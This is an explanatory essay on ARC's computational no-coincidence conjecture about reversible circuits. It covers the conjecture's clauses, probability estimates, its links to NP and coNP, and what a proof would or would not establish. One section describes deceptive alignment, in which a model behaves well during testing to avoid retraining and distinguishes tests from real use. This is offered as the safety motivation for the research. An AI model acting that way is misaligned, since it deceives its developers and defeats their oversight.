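# What a proof of a no-coincidence conjecture would and would not establish for alignment

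## The no-coincidence principle and the conjecture made from it

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science, motivated by AI safety. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, formulated it in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns circuits, networks of simple logical operations that computer scientists use as a model of computation. Roughly, the claim is that whenever a circuit has a certain extremely improbable property, there is a short string that points a fast checking algorithm to structure in the circuit that could account for the property. ARC hopes that explanations of this kind, for neural networks instead of circuits, could reveal when an AI model would deceive its developers. Reaching that goal would still require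 further work after a proof of the conjecture. The idea behind the conjecture is older than concern about AI and unrelated to it.

### Coincidences that turn out to have reasons

Mathematicians hold firm opinions about statements that nobody has proved. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers tries to explain why in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), using the digits of π as one example. A number is normal if every digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run, every pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on for longer strings. Nobody can prove that π is normal, or even rule out that all its digits are 0s and 1s from some point on. Yet hardly any mathematician doubts that it is normal, and the 62.8 trillion digits that computers had produced when Gowers wrote are only part of the reason. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would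 have to be some reason for the bias, and almost every reason one can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Those digits show no such bias, so there is probably none at all.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that a bias would need a reason. Gowers generalizes this premise into the no-coincidence principle, the claim that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. "Reason" is deliberately looser than "proof". ARC suggests that if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be something a person could tell you that would show you why, even if it fell short of a proof.

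One of Gowers's examples is the number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$, which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., less than a trillionth away from a whole number. Number theorists can explain this apparent coincidence by writing the number as a series whose first two terms, $640320^3$ and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are all tiny.

ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, which had a heuristic explanation long before it had a proof. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run each kind makes up half of the primes. But in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes with remainder 3 seemed to be ahead. If you count upwards, primes with remainder 1 do not take the lead until 26,861. The heuristic explanation is that the theory of primes predicts a rough balance between the two remainders when you count both the primes and, at half weight, their squares.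 The square of any odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes with remainder 1 have to be a little scarcer to compensate.

When ARC published its post, mathematicians could prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the primes. This has partly changed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in classes like these two. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the formal version passed a full set of machine checks. Some forms of the bias follow at once:

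- Chebyshev's own conjecture gave each prime $p$ the weight $e^{-xp}$ and had the 3s winning by an unlimited margin as $x$ shrinks to zero. Hardy, Littlewood and Landau showed long ago that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for one particular L-function, as Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, explains, so it is now a theorem.
- Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, showed that the generalised hypothesis is enough to put the 3s ahead almost always, provided each prime counts with weight $1/\sqrt{p}$.

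The unweighted count is harder. Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak worked out in 1994 that the 3s lead about 99.59% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale, but they needed a further assumption about the zeros, called linear independence. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026), a paper on related questions, still needs that assumption. So mathematicians have a convincing reason for the best-known version of the bias, but only a conditional proof.

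Gowers restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements, since anyone can produce a coincidence by choosing a strange enough question. But naturalness is partly a matter of taste, which makes it hard to argue about whether the principle is true. In the discussion below its post, the Alignment Research Center proposes counting instead. Suppose there are 1,024 possibilities, so that it takes ten bits to pick one out, and each has a 1% chance of coming true. About ten will come true by luck, and these don't need an explanation. A coincidence is outrageous when its probability is tiny even after multiplying it by the number of places where one might have found it. Circuits suit this approach because we can count them.

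### Fast checking, NP and coNP

The formal version uses a few concepts from complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Complexity theorists conventionally treat such algorithms as fast. Algorithms whose running time grows exponentially, like $2^n$, soon become impractical as the input grows.

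A verifier is an algorithm that takes a question and a hint and checks the hint. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all possible groups, but given 300 names as a hint, a verifier only has to check 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where each "yes" has a short hint that a polynomial-time verifier can check.

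In coNP, the "no" answers have short hints. "Is this network free of any such group of 300?" is a coNP question. A single group would show that the answer is "no", but it is far from clear what short string could convince a verifier that the answer is "yes". Most complexity theorists believe that in general no such string exists, meaning that NP and coNP are different classes, but they have not been able to prove it.

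### The statement

A logic gate takes in a few bits and outputs a few bits. In a reversible circuit, every gate can be undone. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits and flips the third exactly when the other two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. Because every gate can be undone, different inputs to a reversible circuit always give different outputs, so the circuit permutes its possible inputs.

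Take a reversible circuit $C$ on $3n$ bits. It has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros goes to an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which takes as input such a circuit $C$ and a string π (nothing to do with the number), and which satisfies two clauses:

- Completeness clause: for every circuit $C$ with property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, that makes $V$ accept.
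- Soundness clause: for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such string exists.

ARC calls π an advice string. "Explanation string" describes its purpose better, although acceptance means only that the circuit might have property P.

The Alignment Research Center specifies how to generate a random circuit, though it doubts that the details matter much. The circuit has $n^2$ layers. In each layer, the $3n$ wires go at random into $n$ gates, three wires to a gate, and each gate is a random choice from the $8! = 40{,}320$ reversible functions on three bits. The wide choice of gates does matter. If the circuits used only Toffoli gates, they would all send the all-zeros input to itself, so none could have property P and the conjecture would be trivially true.

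The 99% separates the conjecture from the much older question of whether NP = coNP. If the soundness clause covered every circuit that lacks property P, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any question in coNP. To prove this hardness, take any ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and a single output bit. Build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It changes nothing when $D(x) = 1$ and flips every bit of $z$ when $D(x) = 0$. An input with $z$ all zeros then comes out with $z$ all zeros exactly when $D(x) = 1$. So the new circuit has property P exactly when $D$ never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is a textbook coNP-hard problem. (ARC's footnote ends this argument with "satisfiable" where it needs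 "unsatisfiable".) ARC's researchers don't believe that NP = coNP, but they believe the weaker statement because a verifier that may accept up to 1% of random circuits can accept any circuit that looks suspiciously structured, without settling whether the structure really produces property P.

### How improbable property P is

There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, since the other $2n$ bits are free. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of landing on an output that ends in $n$ zeros. Treating the inputs as roughly independent, the chance that all of them miss is

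$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, there are about a million inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is about 1,024, but property P requires none. The probability of no hits is $e^{-1024}$, or about $10^{-445}$.

Some circuits have property P. The simplest one negates every bit, using $3n$ NOT gates side by side. Any input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ ones, so the output can't end in $n$ zeros. Nobody would call this a coincidence, because the reason is short and obvious from the circuit. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason for it, however complicated.

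At $n = 10$, a probability of $10^{-445}$ is not outrageous by ARC's standard, which takes into account how many circuits there are. The recipe above allows roughly $10^{6400}$ different circuits of that size, so chance alone could produce many with property P. But the probability shrinks double exponentially, which soon outweighs the growth in the number of circuits. At $n = 20$, there are at most about $10^{56{,}000}$ circuits, and each has a chance of about $10^{-455{,}000}$ of having the property. From that size on, one would not expect chance to produce even one example, so the informal principle applies to every circuit that has the property.

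The estimate assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. Cryptographers and complexity theorists conjecture a version of this, that no fast algorithm can tell the two apart if the circuits are deep enough.

ARC chose property P after a simpler version failed. That version used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. But deep random circuits of this kind mostly compute constant functions, so one that always outputs 1 is not surprising. A more serious problem was that a verifier could run the circuit on a handful of random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without reading the explanation string. Property P prevents this. For $n = 100$, a typical random circuit violates the property on only one in $2^{100}$ of the relevant inputs, so even a trillion random tests would almost certainly fail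 to distinguish it from a circuit that has the property.

### Why ARC cares

Trained neural networks are surprising too, because their loss on the training data (the measure of error that training reduces) is far lower than that of networks with random weights. Training explains how the weights came about, but ARC wants to know which structure in the weights makes the loss low, for the network as a whole. Its researchers do not require this explanation to be understandable to humans. They would feed it to other algorithms, for example to estimate the probability of rare and disastrous outputs, or to detect when a network produces a familiar-looking output by an unfamiliar mechanism.

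All of this assumes that such explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks they do because of Gowers's principle, or something close to it, but other researchers it consulted were divided on whether they shared that intuition. The conjecture is an attempt to give them something definite to disagree about. In the version of the post that is open to comments, ARC describes belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for belief in its overall agenda, but adds that nobody there had worked on it directly for a while. If the conjecture turned out to be false for reasons beyond a slip in the wording, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a different line of research.

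The relevant safety problem is deceptive alignment. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it expects this to serve aims that its developers would reject. Such a model might infer that developers retrain models that misbehave, and so behave well until retraining is no longer a threat.

Testing is a weak tool against this because it only shows what the model does on the inputs the testers thought to try. On those inputs, a deceptively aligned model behaves as an honest one would, as long as it can tell tests from real use. Even without deception, testing can miss rare failures. A million tests without a failure support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million. A model that answers a billion queries could therefore still fail three thousand times, even if the queries resemble the tests. Someone who samples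 a large circuit for violations of property P faces much the same problem. An explanation drawn from the weights is appealing because it would not depend on finding the right input.

### Where the conjecture stands

The conjecture appears to be still open in December 2026, with no proof or refutation known. Any such statement is fragile at the moment. The generalised Riemann hypothesis fell in November, and within days AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that result as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP which researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. (The P here is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, not property P.)

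There is some logical support for the belief that nobody has refuted the conjecture. If NP = coNP, then some verifier accepts exactly the circuits with property P, and it satisfies both clauses as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, unless it showed that property P is common among random circuits. ARC thinks this is very unlikely, and would drop the formulation if it happened, since the property would no longer be a coincidence worth explaining. On 3 December 2026, Computational Complexity still listed P versus NP as open and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

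No comparable obstacle is known to rule out a proof, though ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. Its researchers have proved a toy version about graphs. Each random graph has three groups of $n$ points, and each possible line between different groups appears with probability around $n^{-0.5}$. Such a graph typically has around $n^{1.5}$ triangles, and ARC counts more than about $n^{1.75}$ as an outrageous coincidence. There is a verifier that, with the help of a short string, accepts all graphs with that many triangles and almost no random ones, and it runs in less time than counting the triangles would take. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons and to permanents, which are quantities computed from matrices. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting and moved on to circuits.

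There is little direct evidence from circuits themselves. ARC's researchers generated small reversible circuits with property P and in each case could see the reason by looking at the circuit. They do not know whether this continues as circuits grow, and the count above supports the principle mainly for large circuits. ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

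## What each clause of the conjecture promises

A proof of the conjecture would establish a weaker claim than the slogan that every outrageous coincidence has an explanation. Much of the difference comes from easily overlooked words in the conjecture, such as "polynomial" and "random".

### Polynomial length, large circuits

The conjecture requires a single verifier that works for every circuit. If each circuit could have its own verifier, the conjecture would be trivial, because a verifier that always accepts would work for the circuits with property P and one that always rejects would work for the rest.

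The completeness clause caps the length of the explanation string at some polynomial in the size of the circuit, but it does not fix the exponent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks the conjecture is probably still true if the string has to be quasi-linear, meaning that its length is the circuit's size times some power of the logarithm of that size. If a circuit's description has $10^{12}$ symbols, a quasi-linear string with a single logarithm would have about $4 \times 10^{13}$, and a machine that reads a trillion symbols per second would read it in 40 seconds. A quadratic string would have $10^{24}$ symbols and take the same machine nearly 32,000 years. Both lengths satisfy the clause, so a proof of the conjecture as it stands need not provide the short strings that ARC expects.

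The exponent in the verifier's running time multiplies the exponent in the string's length. If the verifier takes quadratic time in the length of its input, it needs about $10^{48}$ steps for the quadratic string and more than $10^{27}$ even for the quasi-linear one.

A polynomial bound also limits only how running time grows with circuit size, not what it is at any particular size. The conjecture therefore implies nothing about any single circuit or neural network. Given a verifier $V$ and a circuit $C_0$, there is always a second verifier that looks up a stored verdict for $C_0$ and runs $V$ on every other circuit. If the stored verdict is right, the new verifier satisfies both clauses and still runs in polynomial time. The same construction works for all circuits of up to a trillion symbols at once, because there are finitely many of them. Nobody could build the table of verdicts, but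 the definition of polynomial time doesn't require that anyone can. The conjecture could therefore be true because of a verifier that merely looks up a stored verdict for every circuit small enough to exist.

The statement is false if taken literally for every $n$. At $n = 1$, ARC's random circuit is a single random gate on three bits. It has property P if all four inputs ending in 0 go to the four outputs ending in 1, which happens for $4! \times 4! = 576$ of the 40,320 possible gates, or one in 70. The verifier has to accept all of these, but it may accept at most 1% of random circuits. This exception is harmless, but the conjecture needs the words "for large enough $n$" to exclude it.

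### Where chance stops producing examples

Somewhere between $n = 10$ and $n = 20$, chance stops being a possible explanation for property P, and an exact count of circuits shows where. In each layer, the $3n$ wires split into $n$ groups of three, which can happen in $(3n)!/(6^n\,n!)$ ways, and each group gets one of 40,320 gates. With $n^2$ layers, the number of circuits is

$$N = \left(\frac{(3n)!}{6^n\,n!}\cdot 40320^{\,n}\right)^{n^2}.$$

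If each of $N$ circuits has property P with probability $e^{-2^n}$, chance alone should produce about $N e^{-2^n}$ examples. That number is large when $\ln N$ is bigger than $2^n$ and practically zero when $\ln N$ is smaller.

| $n$ | $\ln N$ | $2^n$ | Examples expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,768 | 1,024 | about $10^{5969}$ |
| 15 | 52,519 | 32,768 | about $10^{8578}$ |
| 16 | 64,258 | 65,536 | about $10^{-555}$ |
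| 20 | 129,020 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{-399{,}000}$ |

The changeover comes at $n = 16$, by a narrow margin. If we treated the gates within a layer as numbered, we would count some circuits several times and get 17 instead.

Below the changeover, many circuits should have property P for no reason, and the completeness clause covers these too. They don't threaten the conjecture, because the verifier can ignore the string and run the circuit on every input that ends in $n$ zeros. For $n = 15$ there are only about a billion such inputs.

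Above it, $e^{-2^n}$ is no longer a good estimate of how often random circuits have property P. It gives the probability of having P by luck, and circuits that have P because of their structure are much more common than that. For example, ARC's recipe can produce a circuit that has P because it contains one layer of NOT gates and its other gates do nothing. At $n = 20$ this circuit, like any other, comes up with probability around $10^{-56{,}000}$, which is vastly more than the $10^{-455{,}000}$ that the formula gives.

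The formula also assumes that a random circuit behaves like a random permutation. Nobody has proved this in full, but there are solid results for small numbers of inputs. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that random reversible circuits with gates between neighbouring wires are approximately $k$-wise independent once they are deep enough. This means that for any $k$ different inputs, the outputs are jointly almost as random as those of a truly random permutation. *More Efficient $k$-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) has a similar theorem for gates in random positions, which is closer to ARC's recipe.

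Even $k = 2$, where any two inputs behave almost independently, is useful. The number of violations of property P then has a mean and variance of about $2^n$, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of no violations by roughly $2^{-n}$. This is much weaker than $e^{-2^n}$, but at $n = 20$ it is about one in a million, well below the 1% that the soundness clause allows. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, rely on the work of Gay and his co-authors in the same way, and point out that the rarity of property P leaves the verifier some room for false positives.

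The stronger claim, that no fast algorithm can distinguish a deep random circuit from a random permutation, goes back to Gowers. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026) describe it as still wide open in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP. One hoped-for shortcut was an older conjecture that 4-wise independence is enough to fool every fast algorithm if the circuit consists of simple local steps, but Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro refuted a common version of it in 2025.

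Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, calls the rarity of property P a very weak consequence of Gowers's stronger claim. That inference has a gap, because the claim only restricts what fast algorithms can detect, and nobody knows a fast algorithm that detects property P. The results on $k$-wise independence are a safer basis for concluding that P is rare.

### Accepted circuits that lack property P

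The completeness clause implies that if no string makes the verifier accept a circuit, the circuit lacks property P. The conjecture does not guarantee that a circuit has P when the verifier accepts it.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no discernible structure. Write the input as three blocks of $n$ bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Whether the output ends in $n$ zeros depends only on $b$ and $c$, since $a$ just passes through. With $c$ all zeros, there are $2^n$ possible values of $b$, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that all of them miss is

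$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37.$$

So about 37% of these circuits have property P by chance, and the verifier has to accept them. The only structure a string can point to is the untouched block, which the other 63% also have. Unless there is some way to certify the chance outcome itself, the verifier will wrongly accept the other 63% too. The Alignment Research Center considers such mistakes inevitable.

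Each circuit in the 63% violates property P on at least $2^n$ inputs, about as many as an ordinary random circuit does, because any value of $b$ that gives an output ending in $n$ zeros does so for all $2^n$ values of $a$. At $n = 100$, that is at least $10^{30}$ violations in a circuit with an accepted explanation.

The gap widens if the circuit leaves slightly fewer bits untouched. With $n - 10$ untouched bits, there are $2^{n+10}$ separate chances of a violation instead of $2^n$, so the probability of property P drops from $1/e$ to $e^{-1024}$, or about $10^{-445}$. But for $n = 100$ there are more than $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ such circuits, so some should still have the property by chance. The verifier has to accept those, and again the untouched bits are the only evidence it has. If it accepts the whole class, only roughly one in $10^{445}$ of the circuits it accepts will have the property.

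ARC describes a valid string as "compelling evidence" that property P may be true. That description is fair in the $1/e$ case. With $n - 10$ untouched bits, the string raises the probability enormously, from $e^{-2^{100}}$ to $e^{-1024}$, but the property remains all but impossible. An accepted string shows that the circuit differs from a typical random one in a way that could matter for property P. How much the difference matters can vary from case to case, and the verifier's yes-or-no verdict does not indicate how much.

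### An error rate for random circuits only

The soundness clause limits the fraction of random circuits the verifier accepts. This is different from limiting the chance that an acceptance is mistaken, even for random circuits. At $n = 100$, at most about one random circuit in $10^{30}$ has property P, so a verifier that accepted the full 1% allowed would be right about fewer than one in $10^{28}$ of the random circuits it accepted.

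The soundness clause does not limit false acceptances on circuits from any other source. For example, no circuit made entirely of Toffoli gates has property P. These circuits make up a negligible share of ARC's distribution, so a verifier could wrongly accept all of them without reading the string and still satisfy the clause.

Training also produces circuits that are not random draws, so the 1% does not bound the verifier's error rate on them. An adversary who knows that the verifier accepts any circuit with $n$ untouched bits can build one with this feature and plant a violation of property P in the remaining $2n$ bits.

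The completeness clause is much more demanding because it applies to every circuit with property P, including those deliberately scrambled to be unreadable. Dunbar and Aaronson present the conjecture as a way to measure the average-case ability of methods that look inside a model, noting that cryptography can obscure arbitrary AI models in the worst case. "Average-case" fits the soundness clause, but completeness is a worst-case claim. If the conjecture is true, a scrambled circuit with property P still has an explanation string, though it may be hard to find.

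### From 99% to 100%

The natural strict version of the soundness clause covers every circuit that lacks property P, so that the verifier never errs, and it is equivalent to NP = coNP. The clause cannot cover 100% of random circuits, because the verifier has to accept the few that have P.

The hardness construction turns any ordinary circuit $D$ into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. If the verifier never erred, a string it accepted for the reversible circuit would be a short, checkable certificate that $D$ never outputs 1. Every coNP question can be translated into whether some circuit never outputs 1, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then a verifier that never errs exists.

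Questions about reversible circuits are often hard in this way. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved this hardness for deciding whether two such circuits do the same thing on all their wires, including the spare ones used for intermediate results.

With 99%, the argument fails because the reversible circuits in the construction leave $2n$ of their $3n$ bits unchanged, which a random circuit almost never does. The verifier can therefore accept all of them without determining whether $D$ ever outputs 1.

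Hilton's explanation is that 99% of random objects, but not 100%, look random. A random string of ten million bits almost certainly has between 49.9% and 50.1% 0s, but some strings fall outside this range. A verifier for the 99% version can begin with similar crude checks, such as counting each type of gate, and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured.

The number itself is not special. Eric Neyman, also at ARC, calls it a "kind-of lazy" choice that keeps the statement bold without going into how the error rate should depend on other quantities. He suspects that the conjecture remains true even if the verifier may accept only an exponentially small share of random circuits. He also suspects that any fixed error rate ε is achievable, though the string length or running time might be exponential in 1/ε. A verifier with a lower permitted error rate can flag fewer circuits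 as suspicious, so its checks have to be more thorough.

### Amplifying the 99%

If one could reduce the error rate efficiently, the conjecture would come close to implying NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists would take as a reason to reject the conjecture. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how far the error rate can be reduced. The argument starts with a verifier $V$ that satisfies the conjecture and uses $V$ to check its own mistakes.

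Let $F$ be the set of false acceptances, the circuits that lack property P but have a string that $V$ accepts. Membership in $F$ is an NP question, because an input that violates property P, together with the accepted string, is a short proof of membership that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a circuit lacks property P is NP-complete, so every NP question translates into it in polynomial time. There is therefore a polynomial-time translation $f$ from circuits to circuits such that $f(C)$ lacks property P exactly when $C$ is in $F$.

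The improved verifier takes two strings. It accepts $C$ only if $V$ accepts $C$ with the first string and accepts $f(C)$ with the second.

- If $C$ has property P, it is not in $F$, so $f(C)$ has property P as well. Both strings exist, and the completeness clause still holds.
- If $C$ is a false acceptance, $f(C)$ lacks property P. The new verifier repeats the mistake only if $V$ is also wrong about $f(C)$.

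The new verifier therefore makes no new mistakes, and it corrects some old ones unless $f$ turns every false acceptance into another false acceptance. De Bona rules this out with an assumption called Reduction-Regularity, which says that there is a fixed $δ > 0$ such that, for every NP set $L$ containing at most 1% of the circuits that lack property P, some translation sends at least a fraction $δ$ of the members of $L$ to circuits outside $L$. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most $1 - δ$, so after $m$ rounds the rate is at most $0.01 \times (1-δ)^m$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows.

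The bounds on string length and running time grow quickly as the error rate falls. With δ = 0.5, it takes 14 rounds to reduce the error rate from 1% to one in a million. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, every round doubles the exponents in the bounds, so after 14 rounds the exponents are 16,384 times as large. The bounds are still polynomial for any fixed error rate, which is all the conjecture requires. But De Bona's bounds grow exponentially in 1/ε, so they do not carry over to an error rate of zero, where the argument would have given NP = coNP.

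Reduction-Regularity is the weak point. De Bona finds it quite reasonable but worries that the structure that misled the verifier about $C$ might carry over to $f(C)$. The proposed remedy is to translate $C$ first into satisfiability (whether some input makes a formula true) and then back into a reversible circuit, in the hope that this removes the structure.

The way back can add new structure, even though the detour may remove the old. If it uses the construction from the hardness proof, every circuit it produces leaves $2n$ bits unchanged. A verifier that accepts all such circuits would accept every translated circuit, so the round would correct nothing. This does not refute Reduction-Regularity, which requires only that some translation work. But a suitable translation would have to produce circuits that often look random even to a verifier with a helpful string. Hiding the structure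 would not be enough, because the string could reveal it.

Hilton replied that he did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true. He still found the amplified conjecture plausible, because the resources it requires may grow exponentially in 1/ε, and said that an amplification without the extra assumption would not make him much less confident in the principle. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but is not sure how much the amplified version should count against it.

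In the same discussion, De Bona suggested that a stronger form of the assumption could make the verifier's running time grow only in proportion to $\log(1/ε)$. Neyman pointed out that this would imply NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so if the error rate is set below one divided by their number, the verifier cannot make any mistakes. At $n = 20$ the error rate would have to be below roughly $10^{-56{,}000}$, but $\log_2(1/ε)$ would be only about 186,000, which is small enough for a polynomial-time algorithm. Neyman thinks it unlikely that the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP in a way that is fairly easy to show. De Bona answered that the faster bound also needs the translations to stay within one fixed polynomial bound however many rounds there are, and called that assumption "quite optimistic".

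## Why it matters how the conjecture is proved

The conjecture requires only that a suitable verifier exists. One could prove this by showing that NP = coNP, by exploiting a quirk in the formulation, by showing that a verifier must exist without identifying one, or by presenting a verifier that reads structure in the circuit. ARC hopes for the last of these. The other routes would prove the same statement but reveal much less about explanation, and in some cases nothing.

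### A proof that NP = coNP

If NP = coNP, the conjecture follows at once, with explanation strings that certify property P and a verifier that is never wrong.

This is much more than ARC needs, but it would blur the distinction between having property P for a reason and having it by luck, which the no-coincidence principle depends on. Of the earlier circuits that leave their first $n$ bits alone and scramble the rest, about 37% have P by luck. If NP = coNP, every one of these lucky circuits has a short certificate, and no circuit without P does. A short certificate would then no longer be a sign that a circuit has P for a reason.

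Such a proof could still matter for safety. Suppose someone can write "does the model produce a forbidden output on some input of at most a million characters?" as a question about a circuit. If NP = coNP, then whenever the answer is no, a certificate of polynomial length proves it, but that certificate might be far too long to use. The blog Computational Complexity makes a similar point about P = NP, which could be true because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to run.

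Whether NP = coNP is apparently still open. A proof that the two classes differ would also show that P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved as of 3 December 2026. A proof that they are equal would not settle P versus NP, so the blog's verdict doesn't rule one out, but there is no sign of one. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page that tracks open problems, still treated the question as open on 5 December.

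Few experts expect NP to equal coNP. In November Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. Since P = NP would imply NP = coNP, his estimate implies at least a 4% chance that the conjecture is true because NP = coNP.

### ARC's abandoned formulations

ARC's first attempt at the conjecture concerned circuits with one output bit that always output 1. If random circuits behave like random functions, so that each input gives 1 half the time, a verifier could succeed by checking seven fixed inputs and accepting whenever all seven outputs are 1. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, which satisfies the completeness clause, and it would accept a random circuit with probability $1/2^7$, or 0.8%, which satisfies the soundness clause. This version of the conjecture would then have a two-line proof that doesn't explain why any circuit always outputs 1.

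The second attempt used circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. For a random function, this has the same probability as property P, $e^{-2^n}$. Sampling no longer works, because a random function outputs all zeros on only about one input in $2^n$. To reject 99% of random functions, a verifier would have to try about $4.6 \times 2^n$ inputs.

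This version failed because random circuits don't behave like random functions. Suppose that every gate computes a random function of two random wires from the layer before. Run the circuit on two different inputs, and let $d$ be the fraction of wires in a layer on which the two runs differ. A gate in the next layer receives different bits in the two runs with probability $1-(1-d)^2$, and its outputs then differ half the time. The fraction in the next layer is therefore about

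$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-d)^2\right) = d - \tfrac{d^2}{2}.$$

The fraction of wires on which two runs of the circuit with different inputs differ starts at a half, falls to about 2% after 100 layers, and keeps falling. Once the two runs agree on every wire of a layer, they agree in all later layers too. If the circuit is deep enough, this happens for every pair of inputs, so the output is constant.

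A random constant output is all zeros with probability only $1/2^n$, so almost every deep random circuit would have the supposedly outrageous property. Completeness would require the verifier to accept nearly all random circuits, while soundness would require it to accept at most 1% of them. No verifier can do both, so the statement is false. The first version has this problem too, since about half of all deep random circuits always output 1. The first version was therefore either trivially true or trivially false, depending on the choice of random circuits.

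Reversible circuits avoid the collapse because different inputs never produce the same output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) knows of no other flaw, but allows that a clever sampling verifier might make the current version trivial too, in which case it would want to revise the statement. The choice of random distribution could also cause problems. Using only Toffoli gates would make the conjecture trivially true. On the other hand, a commenter on ARC's post pointed out that if exactly 1% of random circuits had property P, the verifier would reach its acceptance limit on those circuits alone. It could then make no mistakes, so its task would be as hard as in the NP = coNP case. ARC replied that it means natural distributions, under which it believes property P is exceptionally rare.

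If the wording has another hidden flaw, the Alignment Research Center expects that the flaw would more likely make the conjecture true than false. Logic alone gives some support for this, because one verifier of any kind is enough to make the statement true, while a flaw that makes it false has to rule out every verifier, including those nobody has thought of.

Earlier versions of the conjecture were false because random circuits had the property too often. The results on $k$-wise independence largely rule this out for property P, but no comparable theorem rules out a verifier that satisfies both clauses by a trick.

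If someone found such a trick, ARC would learn that its formulation was faulty. ARC's confidence in the no-coincidence principle should hardly change, because the trick would work whether or not circuits with property P have it for a reason.

### A verifier that nobody can identify

Mathematicians can often prove that something exists without producing it. One way to do this in complexity theory is to show that one algorithm works if some unproved hypothesis is true and another works if it is false. A proof of the conjecture might have this form, or it might derive a contradiction from the assumption that every verifier fails.

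ARC would then know that every circuit with property P has a string that some fixed verifier can check, which would support one of the assumptions behind its agenda. But nobody would know which verifier to run. Trying all verifiers at once doesn't help, because one of them accepts everything. The proof also wouldn't have to show that the strings describe structure, and ARC concedes that the conjecture allows a verifier whose strings have no natural interpretation as descriptions of structure.

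A disproof could be equally indirect. One commenter argued that nobody could ever prove that a specific infinite family of circuits is a counterexample, because this would require a proof that all the circuits have property P, and that proof could itself serve as the explanation string. The Alignment Research Center replied that this only rules out explicit counterexamples. Someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

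The commenter's idea does narrow the difficulty to circuits that have property P but no short proof of it. Any verifier that satisfies the conjecture can be modified to also accept a formal proof that the circuit has P. Correct proofs exist only for circuits that have P, and the original verifier already had to accept those, so the change adds no errors. Circuits with short proofs of P are therefore never a problem for the conjecture.

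### Why there may be no proof

ZFC is the standard list of axioms for mathematics, and a statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because it expects that nobody can rule out the possibility that some circuit has property P by pure luck.

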